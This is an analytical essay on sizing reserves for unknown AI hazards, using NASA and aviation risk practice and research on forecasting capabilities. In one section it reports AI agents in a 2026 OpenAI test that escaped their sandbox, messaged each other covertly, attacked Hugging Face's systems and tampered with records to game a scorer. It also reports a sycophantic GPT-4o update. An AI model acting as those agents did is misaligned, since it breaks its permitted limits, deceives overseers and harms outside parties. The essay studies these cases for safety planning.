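# Should the Reserve for Unknown AI Hazards Grow with Capability Jumps?

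## What an unknown-hazard reserve is and how its size is expressed

An unknown-hazard reserve is the part of an accepted level of risk that a safety planner sets aside for hazards no one has identified. Suppose a regulator limits the yearly probability of catastrophe from some technology. Engineers list the hazards that could cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and reduce the largest until the total is below the limit. If the total is only just below it, a single missing hazard can push the true risk over the limit. A planner who holds a reserve requires the engineers to meet a lower limit and keeps the difference for hazards they missed.

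NASA, the US space agency, sets a maximum tolerable probability of losing a crew. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes a reserve, called a "safety performance margin", that planners could subtract from that maximum to allow for accidents that analysts did not foresee or did not take seriously enough.

New AI models vary in how much they improve on their predecessors. A much more capable model may be able to do harm in ways that nobody considered when assessing the previous one. The reserve could stay the same share of the total for every release, or it could grow with the size of the improvement. Choosing between these options requires being clear about what the reserve is a share of and what it is meant to cover.

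### Dividing a total among hazards

The teams working to reduce the risks of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons each need to know how much risk they may leave in place, and a total limit alone doesn't specify this. Engineers therefore work backwards from the total, using a procedure that Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) describe in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*. They start with the threshold and ask how reliable each subsystem would have to be to meet it. Several combinations of reliabilities usually would, so the engineers pick one, a step that Youngblood and Dezfuli call allocation.

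Civil aviation did this with round numbers. Regulators aimed for at most one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. They arbitrarily assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred failure conditions capable of bringing it down, and gave each a hundredth of the target, or one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit as an example of an explicit risk criterion. Because the hundred shares use up the whole target, the scheme has room for unforeseen failure conditions only if engineers identify fewer than a hundred, or if those they identify are less likely than their limits allow.

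Some proposals for AI also use the language of budgets. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget divided across capabilities, and a developer that concentrates on coding might allot a larger portion to cyber misuse. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating AI risk continuously, has separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models, which add up to the total with no remainder.

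Much of the industry has yet to set a total risk target. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, meaning levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, rather than stated probabilities of harm, and that rules for adding several risks together are often absent or implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for ruling out "severe harm" without defining the term or stating a maximum acceptable risk.

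### Why the listed hazards add up to too little

If an assessment lists hazards with small, non-overlapping probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the known risk K is their sum. The actual risk has a further term:

actual risk = K + U

U is the risk the assessment missed. It cannot be negative, so K understates the actual risk unless the assessors missed nothing or overstated the risk from the listed hazards by at least U.

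Youngblood and Dezfuli illustrate the difficulty with road deaths. Someone estimating them without accident statistics would have to list every way a distracted or drowsy driver might collide with another car at a junction, and would leave out quite a lot, especially with little experience of driving. Accident statistics make such a list unnecessary for cars, but for a novel system the list is most of what analysts have. They add that analysts also leave things out because they favour the parts they can model with least uncertainty and ease off once the answer looks good enough to convince a reviewer.

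The sources for a list of AI hazards have their own gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which over-represent incidents that drew public attention, and that past incidents cannot represent kinds that have not yet happened. Many developers' frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover its tools, access and setting in deployment less systematically.

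Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, raised the incompleteness problem. They argued that no finite list can cover everything that could happen, so even careful work on the listed scenarios should not reassure anyone. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, accepted that premise and proposed adding a category called "other" to every list, to hold all the scenarios nobody had thought of. The question is then what probability to assign to "other" given the evidence. Some evidence is always available, because any scenario that had already happened would be listed separately, so nothing in "other" has happened yet. This is useful evidence after decades of operation, but very weak evidence for a model released last week. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that incompleteness alone cannot settle the case against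 reactors, since any alternative also has unlisted hazards.

### What the margin is for

People use "margin" for at least three different things, and a single reserve meant to cover all of them will probably be the wrong size for each.

Unknown hazards are those missing from the list of identified hazards. Wrong actions by operators set off the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Risk analyses at the time did not cover errors of that kind, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

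Underappreciated hazards are those that assessors have identified but whose risk they have underestimated. Both space shuttle disasters involved such hazards. Engineers knew before the loss of Challenger in 1986 that the O-rings sealing its booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the low estimates largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to weak validation, since nobody had adequately checked the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions. Only the underestimated part of such a hazard's risk counts as missed. If assessors estimate 5 units and the true risk is 25, then 5 units count toward K and 20 toward U.

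Dezfuli and colleagues reserve "underappreciated" for cases where people lacked knowledge of how the harm arises. A hazard that scored low because nobody did the detailed work does not qualify. Between these two cases are factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for treating, which the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, described in draft guidance. Loss of control over an AI system looks like one of these. People in the field know about it, but the lack of historical data makes it very hard to quantify. It needs its own allocation, however rough, because covering it from the reserve would leave less for hazards nobody has identified.

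The last use of a margin is to cover uncertainty about the numbers themselves. The NRC separates uncertainty about inputs and models from uncertainty about completeness, and the reserve covers only the latter. In the NASA approach that Dezfuli and colleagues describe, analysts attach a probability distribution to each input, carry the distributions through the model, and compare the mean result with the limit. If assessors think that cyberattacks by autonomous agents contribute between 5 and 45 units, with a mean of 20, they add 20 units to K, and the width of the range does not affect the size of the reserve.

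Youngblood and Dezfuli doubt that analysts with sparse evidence can justify any single probability distribution, and they discuss working with a set of plausible ones. If the known risk is under its limit for some of these distributions and over it for others, the analysis has not settled the decision.

AI regulation already calls for a margin of this last kind. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that accounts for such things as capability gains after the assessment, tests that don't elicit everything a model can do, and users getting around safeguards. Most of these examples concern hazards the developer has already named, and a developer could provide for all of them and still hold nothing back for an unlisted hazard. Ziosi and colleagues add that many developers leave out even this margin.

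### From a ratio to a fraction

Four quantities are enough to state any rule for the reserve:

- T, the total risk target: the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that the planner accepts from all hazards together.
- K, the known risk: the part of the probability that the assessment attributes to hazards it has identified and modelled.
- R, the unknown-hazard reserve: the part of T that the planner assigns to no identified hazard.
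- M, the margin ratio: unknown and underappreciated risk divided by known risk, or U/K.

The reserve has to cover underappreciated hazards as well as unknown ones, because M includes both. Benjamin and colleagues use this margin ratio for spacecraft and suggest values from 0 to about 9. They also report the ratio of total risk to known risk, which is always M + 1. A system five times as dangerous as its assessment implied therefore has an M of 4.

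A planner who believes in some value of M expects an actual risk of K + MK, or K(1 + M). Keeping that within T means keeping K at or below T/(1 + M). The rest of T is the reserve:

R = T − T/(1 + M) = T × M/(1 + M)

R/T = M/(1 + M)

Running it backwards, a reserve that is a fraction f of the total implies a margin ratio of f/(1 − f).

| Margin ratio M | Reserve as a share of T | Limit on known risk if T is 100 units |
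|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |

If a reserve of 20 percent is meant to be large enough, setting it amounts to claiming that everything the assessors missed comes to at most a quarter of what they found. When the reserve is already large, a small increase in the percentage can sharply reduce what the known hazards may use. Raising it from 80 to 90 percent, for example, cuts that amount in half.

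By the same conversion, a fixed fraction is a multiplicative rule with a constant ratio. With a limit of 100 units, a planner who always holds back 20 percent approves a release if its known risk is 80 units or less. A planner who always multiplies known risk by 1.25 approves it if the result is 100 or less, so the two approve the same releases. The dispute is therefore over whether M changes with novelty. Advocates of larger reserves for larger jumps have to hold that M rises as a model departs further from past experience, while advocates of a constant share have to hold that it doesn't, or that nobody can tell by how much.

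A more capable model can bring more missed risk without changing M, provided its known risk rises in proportion. If M is 1 and known risk goes from 10 units to 40, missed risk also goes from 10 to 40, and the right limit on known risk stays at 50. Evidence that more powerful models bring more missed risk is therefore not enough to justify a growing share, because missed risk must also grow faster than known risk.

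### A limit on known risk, and an estimate of missed risk

R is a chosen number, while U is a property of the system that nobody knows. The reserve works as a planning limit, so known risk may not exceed T − R. If it stays within that limit, Dezfuli and colleagues say, there is "reasonable assurance" that the actual risk is tolerable. That assurance is only as reliable as the estimate of missed risk used to set R. With a reserve of 20 units, a known risk of 80, and a true margin ratio of 2, the release passes and the calculation looks the same as if the estimate had been right, but the missed risk is 160 units and the actual risk is 240.

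Project managers hold similar reserves of money, but they find out whether the reserve was big enough. Benjamin and colleagues write that a cost overrun shows up while the programme is running, whereas analysts can only infer the probability of a disaster from models when a system has little operating history. A reserve of money also pays for the overrun when it comes, while a risk reserve only forces the risk from known hazards lower beforehand.

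When known risk exceeds the limit, Dezfuli and colleagues allow two remedies. Engineers can reduce the known hazards, or the programme can change its organisation or design approach in ways that make missed hazards less likely and so justify a smaller margin. Discovering a new hazard does not justify drawing on the margin. In their example, the new hazard raises the known risk above the limit, and the engineers add safeguards until it is back within the limit. The margin is reduced separately, as tests and operation provide evidence about safety. They also have the organisation one level above the system's builder set the margin, so the people who must work within it do not decide its size.

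### An example with three releases

The numbers here are invented for illustration. T, the yearly probability of catastrophe the planner accepts, is divided into 100 units. A developer has one fully assessed model and is considering three possible successors. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. How reliably any such score tracks novelty is a separate problem.

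| Release | Capability jump |
|---|---|
| Small update | 1 point |
| Ordinary new model | 3 points |
| Large jump | 10 points |

The full 100 units apply to each release separately. This is a simplification, because several models in use at once would have to share them. The jump is measured from the last model that assessors examined in full, not from the last model on sale. If a developer ships ten one-point updates in a row without a full assessment, the tenth update brings the jump to ten points.

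With a fixed reserve of 20 percent, all three releases get the same limit of 80 units for known hazards. If the margin ratio were 0.25 for the small update and 4 for the large jump, the large jump's limit would be 20.

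## Whether larger capability jumps bring more unforeseen hazards

The case for holding a larger reserve after a larger capability jump has three premises:

1. New capabilities make new kinds of harm possible.
2. People who assessed earlier models could not have listed those harms.
3. The combined risk from unlisted harms rises with the size of the jump.

The argument for a larger reserve needs all three premises. If new capabilities only make familiar harms more likely, the extra risk belongs under known hazards, where assessors can estimate it. If assessors could have listed the new harms, improving their list would help more than enlarging the reserve. If small updates bring as much unlisted risk as large jumps do, every release needs the same reserve. Even if all three premises hold, the reserve's share of the total should grow only if missed risk grows faster than known risk.

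### New capabilities and new kinds of harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing risk and a Critical threshold for models that open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". In biology, meaningfully helping a novice make a known threat counts as High, while enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one counts as Critical. Under this scheme, a model can become much more capable and still only make existing harms easier to cause.

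Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether larger models acquire new abilities or just get steadily better at old ones. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, a definition quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models' results. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many readers took this as evidence that capabilities can't be forecast.

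In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that much of the apparent suddenness could come from the choice of score. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and graders give credit only when every digit is right. If errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 80 to 95 percent raises its score from 11 to 60 percent.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews later work on emergent abilities. Du and colleagues proposed tracking a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) instead of its size, and calling an ability emergent if only models with a low enough loss have it. Lu and colleagues doubted that these abilities were new, and attributed them to memory, knowledge of language and the models' use of examples in the prompt.

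A score that rises gradually helps forecasters, but the harm can still arrive suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The later Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. An attacker who gets halfway may achieve little, so the number of completed attacks is a better measure of harm, though the average number of steps gives earlier warning.

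The institute designed this test around a hazard it already had in mind, so the results show that known risk rose steeply from one model to another, but not whether unlisted risk rose too. If known risk rose faster than unlisted risk, the margin ratio would fall, and the right reserve would be a smaller share of the total.

### Forecasting a capability before it appears

Assessors are more likely to list a harm if they can predict the capability behind it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as models got better at predicting text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or rose sharply in a way that is hard to extrapolate. Only the last resembles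 emergence, so the study doesn't show that most abilities appear suddenly.

The experimental set-up also mattered. A test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one project and a clean one in another, and the two set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty.

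The same three researchers and two colleagues later developed such a technique. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), they trained a neural network to continue the curve of a model's past results instead of fitting a formula to it. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percent on average, against 3.56 percent for a standard formula, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that much of the irregularity can be forecast. But the average error can be low even if the forecasts for a few tasks are far off, and a reserve is meant to cover those large misses.

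Chance may limit how accurate any forecast can be. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the training data. On an addition task, models of the same size split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The same ability seemed to emerge suddenly or smoothly depending on which seeds a researcher picked.

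*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed this up during training, with ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task. If the same holds for frontier models, which are far larger, two models with equal overall scores could have different abilities, and the size of a capability jump would be a poor guide to which hazards came with it.

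Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports using an internal precursor to forecast when an ability would emerge in individual small models. In a test where Howe prevented the ability from forming, the precursor alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs, while a stricter rule that combined it with other evidence gave none. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its tests on public models could not check forecasts for individual runs.

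These methods all require the forecaster to choose an ability in advance. Hu and colleagues' method requires a model's past scores on a task, and Howe's requires a precursor specific to the ability. The methods can be used to predict when a capability is likely to arrive, but only if someone already suspects it.

Forecasts of rare behaviour have the same requirement. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the worst cases at that larger scale from the small test. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

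ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a nearly straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to cases too rare for the test to contain. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

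That is useful for a hazard already on the list, such as a model giving instructions for making a particular dangerous chemical. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries resemble the test queries, and a user with a new idea would break that assumption. They also extrapolate from a few queries to many on the same model, which doesn't predict how its successor will behave.

### Listing a hazard before anyone can measure it

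Assessors can list a hazard without forecasting when it will arrive. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of large AI developers. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes three areas that members increasingly agree belong in their safety frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. The forum calls the third "entirely novel", so developers had listed at least one kind of harm without a historical example of it. This counts against the premise that nobody could list new harms beforehand.

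The same frameworks leave gaps on purpose. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if people can measure it and identify a plausible path from it to severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives priority to risks from foreseeable capabilities and leaves more speculative ones, including novel risks from superintelligence, to later work. These are sensible ways to direct scarce effort, but they mean that some harms will not get priority until someone can describe how they would happen.

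Other gaps come from work nobody has done. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Assessors can now reduce the risk from harms they could have listed but didn't, by spending more time on the list. For harms they couldn't have listed, they have to learn from the new model or hold a reserve.

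### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet, but they found an unapproved way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked outside systems.

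Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of a collective search for a way to get passing scores anyway. It seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked.

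OpenAI and other developers had named many elements of this incident more than a year earlier:

| Element of the incident | Closest entry in earlier frameworks |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack by a model | OpenAI tracked this capability and set thresholds for it; the Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats |
| Leaving the test environment | OpenAI warned of models that could bypass sandboxes, the isolated computers used for testing |
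| Acting without human direction | OpenAI listed long sequences of undirected actions, including a cyberattack, as an area for research |
| Tampering with records to fool a scorer | OpenAI listed deception and other ways of undermining safeguards |
| Coordination among many agents with separate tasks | OpenAI listed collusion with models that oversee other models; Shah and colleagues named harms from interactions among several AI systems, but left them out of scope |

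Most of the incident was therefore underappreciated rather than unknown. Coordination among large numbers of separate agents is the best candidate for an unknown hazard, since OpenAI's listed categories do not include it. Yet the company had some warning even of this, because an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

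The answer also depends on how finely a planner divides hazards. "An AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company" covers the whole incident, and OpenAI had anticipated most of that. Adding the shared message board, the division of labour and the interest in the scorer would make the description too specific for almost any list. Planners will find unknown hazards after every incident if their descriptions are detailed, but hardly any if they are broad. A margin ratio estimated at one level of detail therefore can't be applied to a hazard list that uses another.

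Some of what went wrong shouldn't count toward the reserve. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Leaving available monitors off resembles the skipped detailed work that Dezfuli and colleagues exclude from the margin, and a developer can fix it without enlarging the reserve.

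OpenAI's estimate warrants some caution because the company used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Whether missed risk grows with the jump

Shah and colleagues write that if developers went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, it seems very likely that there would be "some major problem that we failed to foresee". Their plan relies on progress being roughly continuous, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort do not bring huge leaps in general ability. They can then test their safety methods on each generation and find mistaken assumptions as they go. Their prediction concerns a jump far bigger than any between recent models, so a planner can't use it to estimate how much more risk a ten-point jump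 brings than a three-point one.

One reason to expect a large difference is that capabilities can be dangerous in combination. Suppose each new capability is harmless alone but some pairs are dangerous. Three new capabilities form 3 pairs with one another and ten form 45, so missed risk could rise much faster than the number of capabilities. Ten releases that each added one capability would eventually create the same 45 pairs, but assessors could study a few at a time and fix problems before the next release, which they can't do if all ten arrive at once. The size of this effect depends on how many combinations are dangerous, which nobody has measured.

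Developers also miss hazards in small changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Because the change was small, a reserve tied to the capability jump would have been close to its minimum. Sycophancy was a known fault of language models, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure it, so this was another underappreciated hazard. The update did not cause a catastrophe, and this case is little evidence of how often small updates would.

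The 2026 Hugging Face incident is a partial parallel. The internal model that drove most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and some agents running on Sol also took part. Scale is only a rough guide to capability, and OpenAI describes the internal model as highly capable, so the jump may still have been considerable. But other things had changed, including the rates of two behaviours that later featured in the incident. OpenAI found that probing the surrounding computer systems and sending unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

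The test conditions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. Using ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A planner who looked only at the model's capability score would have set the same reserve with or without them.

The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. Testing one agent would understate what 1,200 could do. Agents often took on tasks for the group, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for it.

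Heavier use can expose a hazard even when the model has not changed. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries has a 0.1 percent chance of catching it, while a million queries from real users have a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once. A developer that opens an old model to many more people can therefore need more protection against missed hazards than one that releases a better model to a small group.

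Missed risk may still tend to rise with capability, since a tendency allows exceptions, but the exceptions weaken the case for using capability alone to set the reserve. Training methods, safeguards, and the numbers of agents and users can all change between releases with similar capability scores, and a measure of novelty could include them.

### More capable models as a way to find hazards

A more capable model may also help people find hazards they missed. Suppose known risk and missed risk are 20 units each, so the margin ratio is 1. If better tools reveal half the missed risk, known risk rises to 30, missed risk falls to 10, and the ratio drops to a third. Total risk stays at 40 until engineers address the hazards they now know about. If tools improved fast enough, a larger jump could even justify a smaller reserve.

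Developers are counting on some help of this kind. Shah and colleagues expect the monitoring of AI systems to improve as capabilities do, and they plan to use AI to oversee systems that humans can no longer supervise alone. Since the July incident, OpenAI has been investing in automation that uses its models to continually test its isolated environments against simulated attacks. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could help automated searches for harmful behaviour by showing which of several models should get more of the available computing power.

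The same abilities help whoever uses them first. OpenAI had tested the environment that was supposed to contain its agents, and the agents still found weaknesses in it that OpenAI didn't know about. The reserve can shrink only if defenders use the new model on the right systems and have time to repair the weaknesses it finds before other people or agents exploit them.

A large jump makes it harder to use AI to examine a new model. When the model arrives, its predecessor is the strongest tool that assessors have fully examined. If the predecessor is only slightly weaker, it may work well for assessing the new model's behaviour. After a large jump it may miss things, and Shah and colleagues note that supervision gets more difficult as the gap between supervisor and system widens. Assessors could use the new model to help examine itself, but they would then be relying on a system they had not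 yet shown to be reliable. Capability is therefore likely to help least when the proposed reserve would be largest, and to help more as people gain experience with the model.

### Why a list of incidents does not give a rate

GPT-4o and Hugging Face are two well-known cases, but adding more like them would not settle how missed risk depends on the size of the capability jump. Calculating the rate of missed hazards for each jump size also requires the total number of releases with jumps of that size, including those after which nobody found a missed hazard.

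Suppose developers made 10 large jumps and 100 small updates, and three publicly known incidents followed each kind. The rate of known incidents would be ten times as high for large jumps, 30 percent against 3 percent, even though the equal counts would suggest that size makes no difference. But if every incident after a large jump became public and only one in ten after a small update did, there would have been 30 incidents after the small updates, and the two actual rates would be equal.

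Such unequal attention is plausible. A major release draws more testers, journalists and users, so people have more chances to notice a fault. It may also get more testing before release, which removes faults that would remain in a small update. The first effect raises the observed rate of faults and the second lowers it, and nobody can correct for them without knowing how closely people examined each release.

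Incidents such as flattery by a chatbot or a break-in at a software company can reveal what kinds of hazard assessors overlook or underestimate, but they are much weaker evidence about the yearly probability of catastrophe, which is what the total limit restricts. A planner who counted every incident equally could conclude that missed risk was spread evenly across releases even if nearly all the missed catastrophic risk came from the largest jumps.

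METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that one of METR's questions is whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. The answer would show whether earlier testing could have caught it. To estimate how missed risk changes with the size of a capability jump, researchers would also need comparable records of releases where nothing went wrong.

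## Fixed reserves and reserves that grow by a set amount

Until researchers have such records, a planner must choose a reserve without knowing how missed risk depends on the size of a jump. The simplest rule is to hold back the same share of the total risk target for every release. In the example with three releases, a share of 20 percent means a reserve of 20 units each. This reserve is the right size if missed risk stays at a quarter of known risk, however large the jump.

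### The case for a fixed share

An auditor can check a fixed reserve with very little information. Once the regulator has set the target and the share, the auditor only has to check the known risk, which every rule requires. A rule based on the jump also requires capability scores for the new model and the last fully assessed one, and agreement on what counts as a full assessment. If each index point adds 3 units to the reserve, a two-point disagreement moves the limit on known risk by 6 units.

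A developer also can't shrink a fixed reserve by arguing that its new model is ordinary. Under other rules it would have a motive to try, since a smaller reserve means less work on known hazards. It also knows more about the model than the regulator does. People can also believe such an argument sincerely. Benjamin and colleagues cite Starbuck and Milliken, who argued that 24 successful shuttle flights had made NASA so confident that it kept fine-tuning the design until Challenger broke apart.

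A reserve of 20 units may be far too little for a large jump, but the planner can choose a bigger share. Holding back 40 percent every time would give the large jump 40 units, but the small update would then also have to get its known risk down to 60. Often that takes only extra time and money. But a small update may be a repair, and if a strict limit delays it, people go on using the faulty model.

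### Aviation's hundred failure conditions

Civil aviation has limited each catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour for about half a century, so its experience is a partial test of a fixed division. The limit goes back to Concorde. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which gave a target of one in ten million per flight hour. They divided this target among an assumed hundred conditions because they considered it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results.

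The FAA now presents the count as history but keeps the limit that came from it. Its European counterpart, EASA, uses matching probability terms. The aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) still uses the same count to explain the European limit.

The number of conditions matters because the limit applies to each one separately. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined probability would be three times the original target. With 1,000, it would be one in a million per flight hour, the rate the British regulators had estimated for severe accidents from all causes.

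There are reasons to think the count has grown. In the preamble to its 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, the FAA notes that aircraft systems are much more integrated than they were in 1970, when it set its earlier criteria. The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that EASA applies the same one-in-a-billion limit to some new vertical take-off aircraft, and argues for revisiting old assumptions.

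In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one engineer suggests that a modern aircraft may contain many more pieces of equipment that can fail catastrophically than was assumed when the limit was set. The engineer calls the limit a legacy number that might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive. This is an informal guess, and the engineer half-remembered the assumed count as 10. A reply corrects it to 100, citing a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye.

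The FAA has kept the same limit and dealt with complexity in other ways. It does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Nor does it accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In 1998 a working group warned that methods designed for simpler systems might not cover highly integrated ones, and the industry added checks on the development process to catch design errors and unexpected interactions.

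The FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for a particular design, when the design has novel or unusual features. Its 2024 rule also limits the chance of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. After a recommendation from US accident investigators, the FAA issued guidance on justifying the assumptions and data used to assess new technology. The investigators had also asked for these assessments to be suitably conservative, which is close to asking for a novelty margin without specifying its size.

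The FAA says it keeps the old values because aircraft in service remain acceptably safe, and it credits fail-safe design and qualitative judgement as well as the numbers. Aviation is therefore good evidence that a fixed number can work alongside other rules that deal with novelty, but weak evidence for using one alone. Aviation regulators also had decades of flights in which crashes would probably have exposed a badly wrong number.

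A fixed reserve for AI would avoid one weakness of the aviation scheme, because assessors would add up the known hazards before comparing them with the limit. If they identified three times as many hazards as before, the total would include the additional ones. Neither scheme can account for an increase in hazards that nobody has identified.

### A set amount for each index point

How engineers reduce known risk partly determines whether missed risk stays in proportion to it. Suppose a model has 60 units of known risk and 15 of missed risk, and engineers halve the known risk. If they do this by isolating the model more securely from other computers, they probably also prevent some kinds of escape nobody had imagined, and missed risk may halve too. If they do it by training the model to refuse questions about one family of toxins, missed risk probably stays at 15, which is now half of known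 risk instead of a quarter.

A fixed fraction suits broad safeguards such as isolation. When safeguards are narrow, the planner needs to reserve a number of units that doesn't shrink as engineers deal with the listed hazards. The additive rule does this and makes the number depend on the capability jump.

A standard insurance model leads to a rule of this form. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to AI. In the model, catastrophes arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected total loss is the arrival rate multiplied by the average loss and the length of the period.

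The same arithmetic works if hazards arrive with capability instead of time. A hazard class is a group of ways to cause harm that share a mechanism, such as cyberattacks by autonomous agents. Suppose each index point brings an average of λ new hazard classes that assessors miss, and each class carries an average of s units of yearly risk. For a jump of g points,

expected missed risk = λ × s × g

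If λ is 0.3 and s is 10, each point adds 3 units. The planner might also hold a base of 10 units for missed hazards that have nothing to do with the jump, such as those from a new training method or a larger number of users. The reserve is then

R = 10 + 3g

That gives 13 units for the small update, 19 for the ordinary new model and 40 for the large jump. The additive rule reserves less than a fixed 20 units for jumps of up to about 3.3 points and more for larger jumps. At 30 points the reserve would take up the whole target, so the developer could not release the model however low its known risk was.

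Nobody has measured λ or s for AI, so these figures only illustrate the rule. A planner who adopts it must guess a base and an amount per point, while the fixed rule requires one guess. The extra guess is worthwhile only if it roughly matches real growth.

### When the average is a poor guide

Even if both guesses are right, a reserve equal to the expected missed risk will often be too small for a particular release. With λ at 0.3, a ten-point jump brings three missed classes on average, and the reserve of 40 units covers exactly three. If missed classes occur independently, there is a 35 percent chance of four or more.

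A planner who cares about the average probability of catastrophe over many releases can accept this, because releases with fewer hazards than expected offset those with more. Someone who wants each release to stay within the target needs a larger reserve. The last column below shows the smallest reserve that would be enough at least 95 percent of the time, if every missed class carries exactly 10 units.

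| Release | Fixed rule | Additive rule, average | Additive rule, 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update (1 point) | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Ordinary new model (3 points) | 20 | 19 | 40 |
| Large jump (10 points) | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The reserves in the last column still grow with the jump, but not linearly. The first point adds 10 units to the base, and the next nine add 50 in total.

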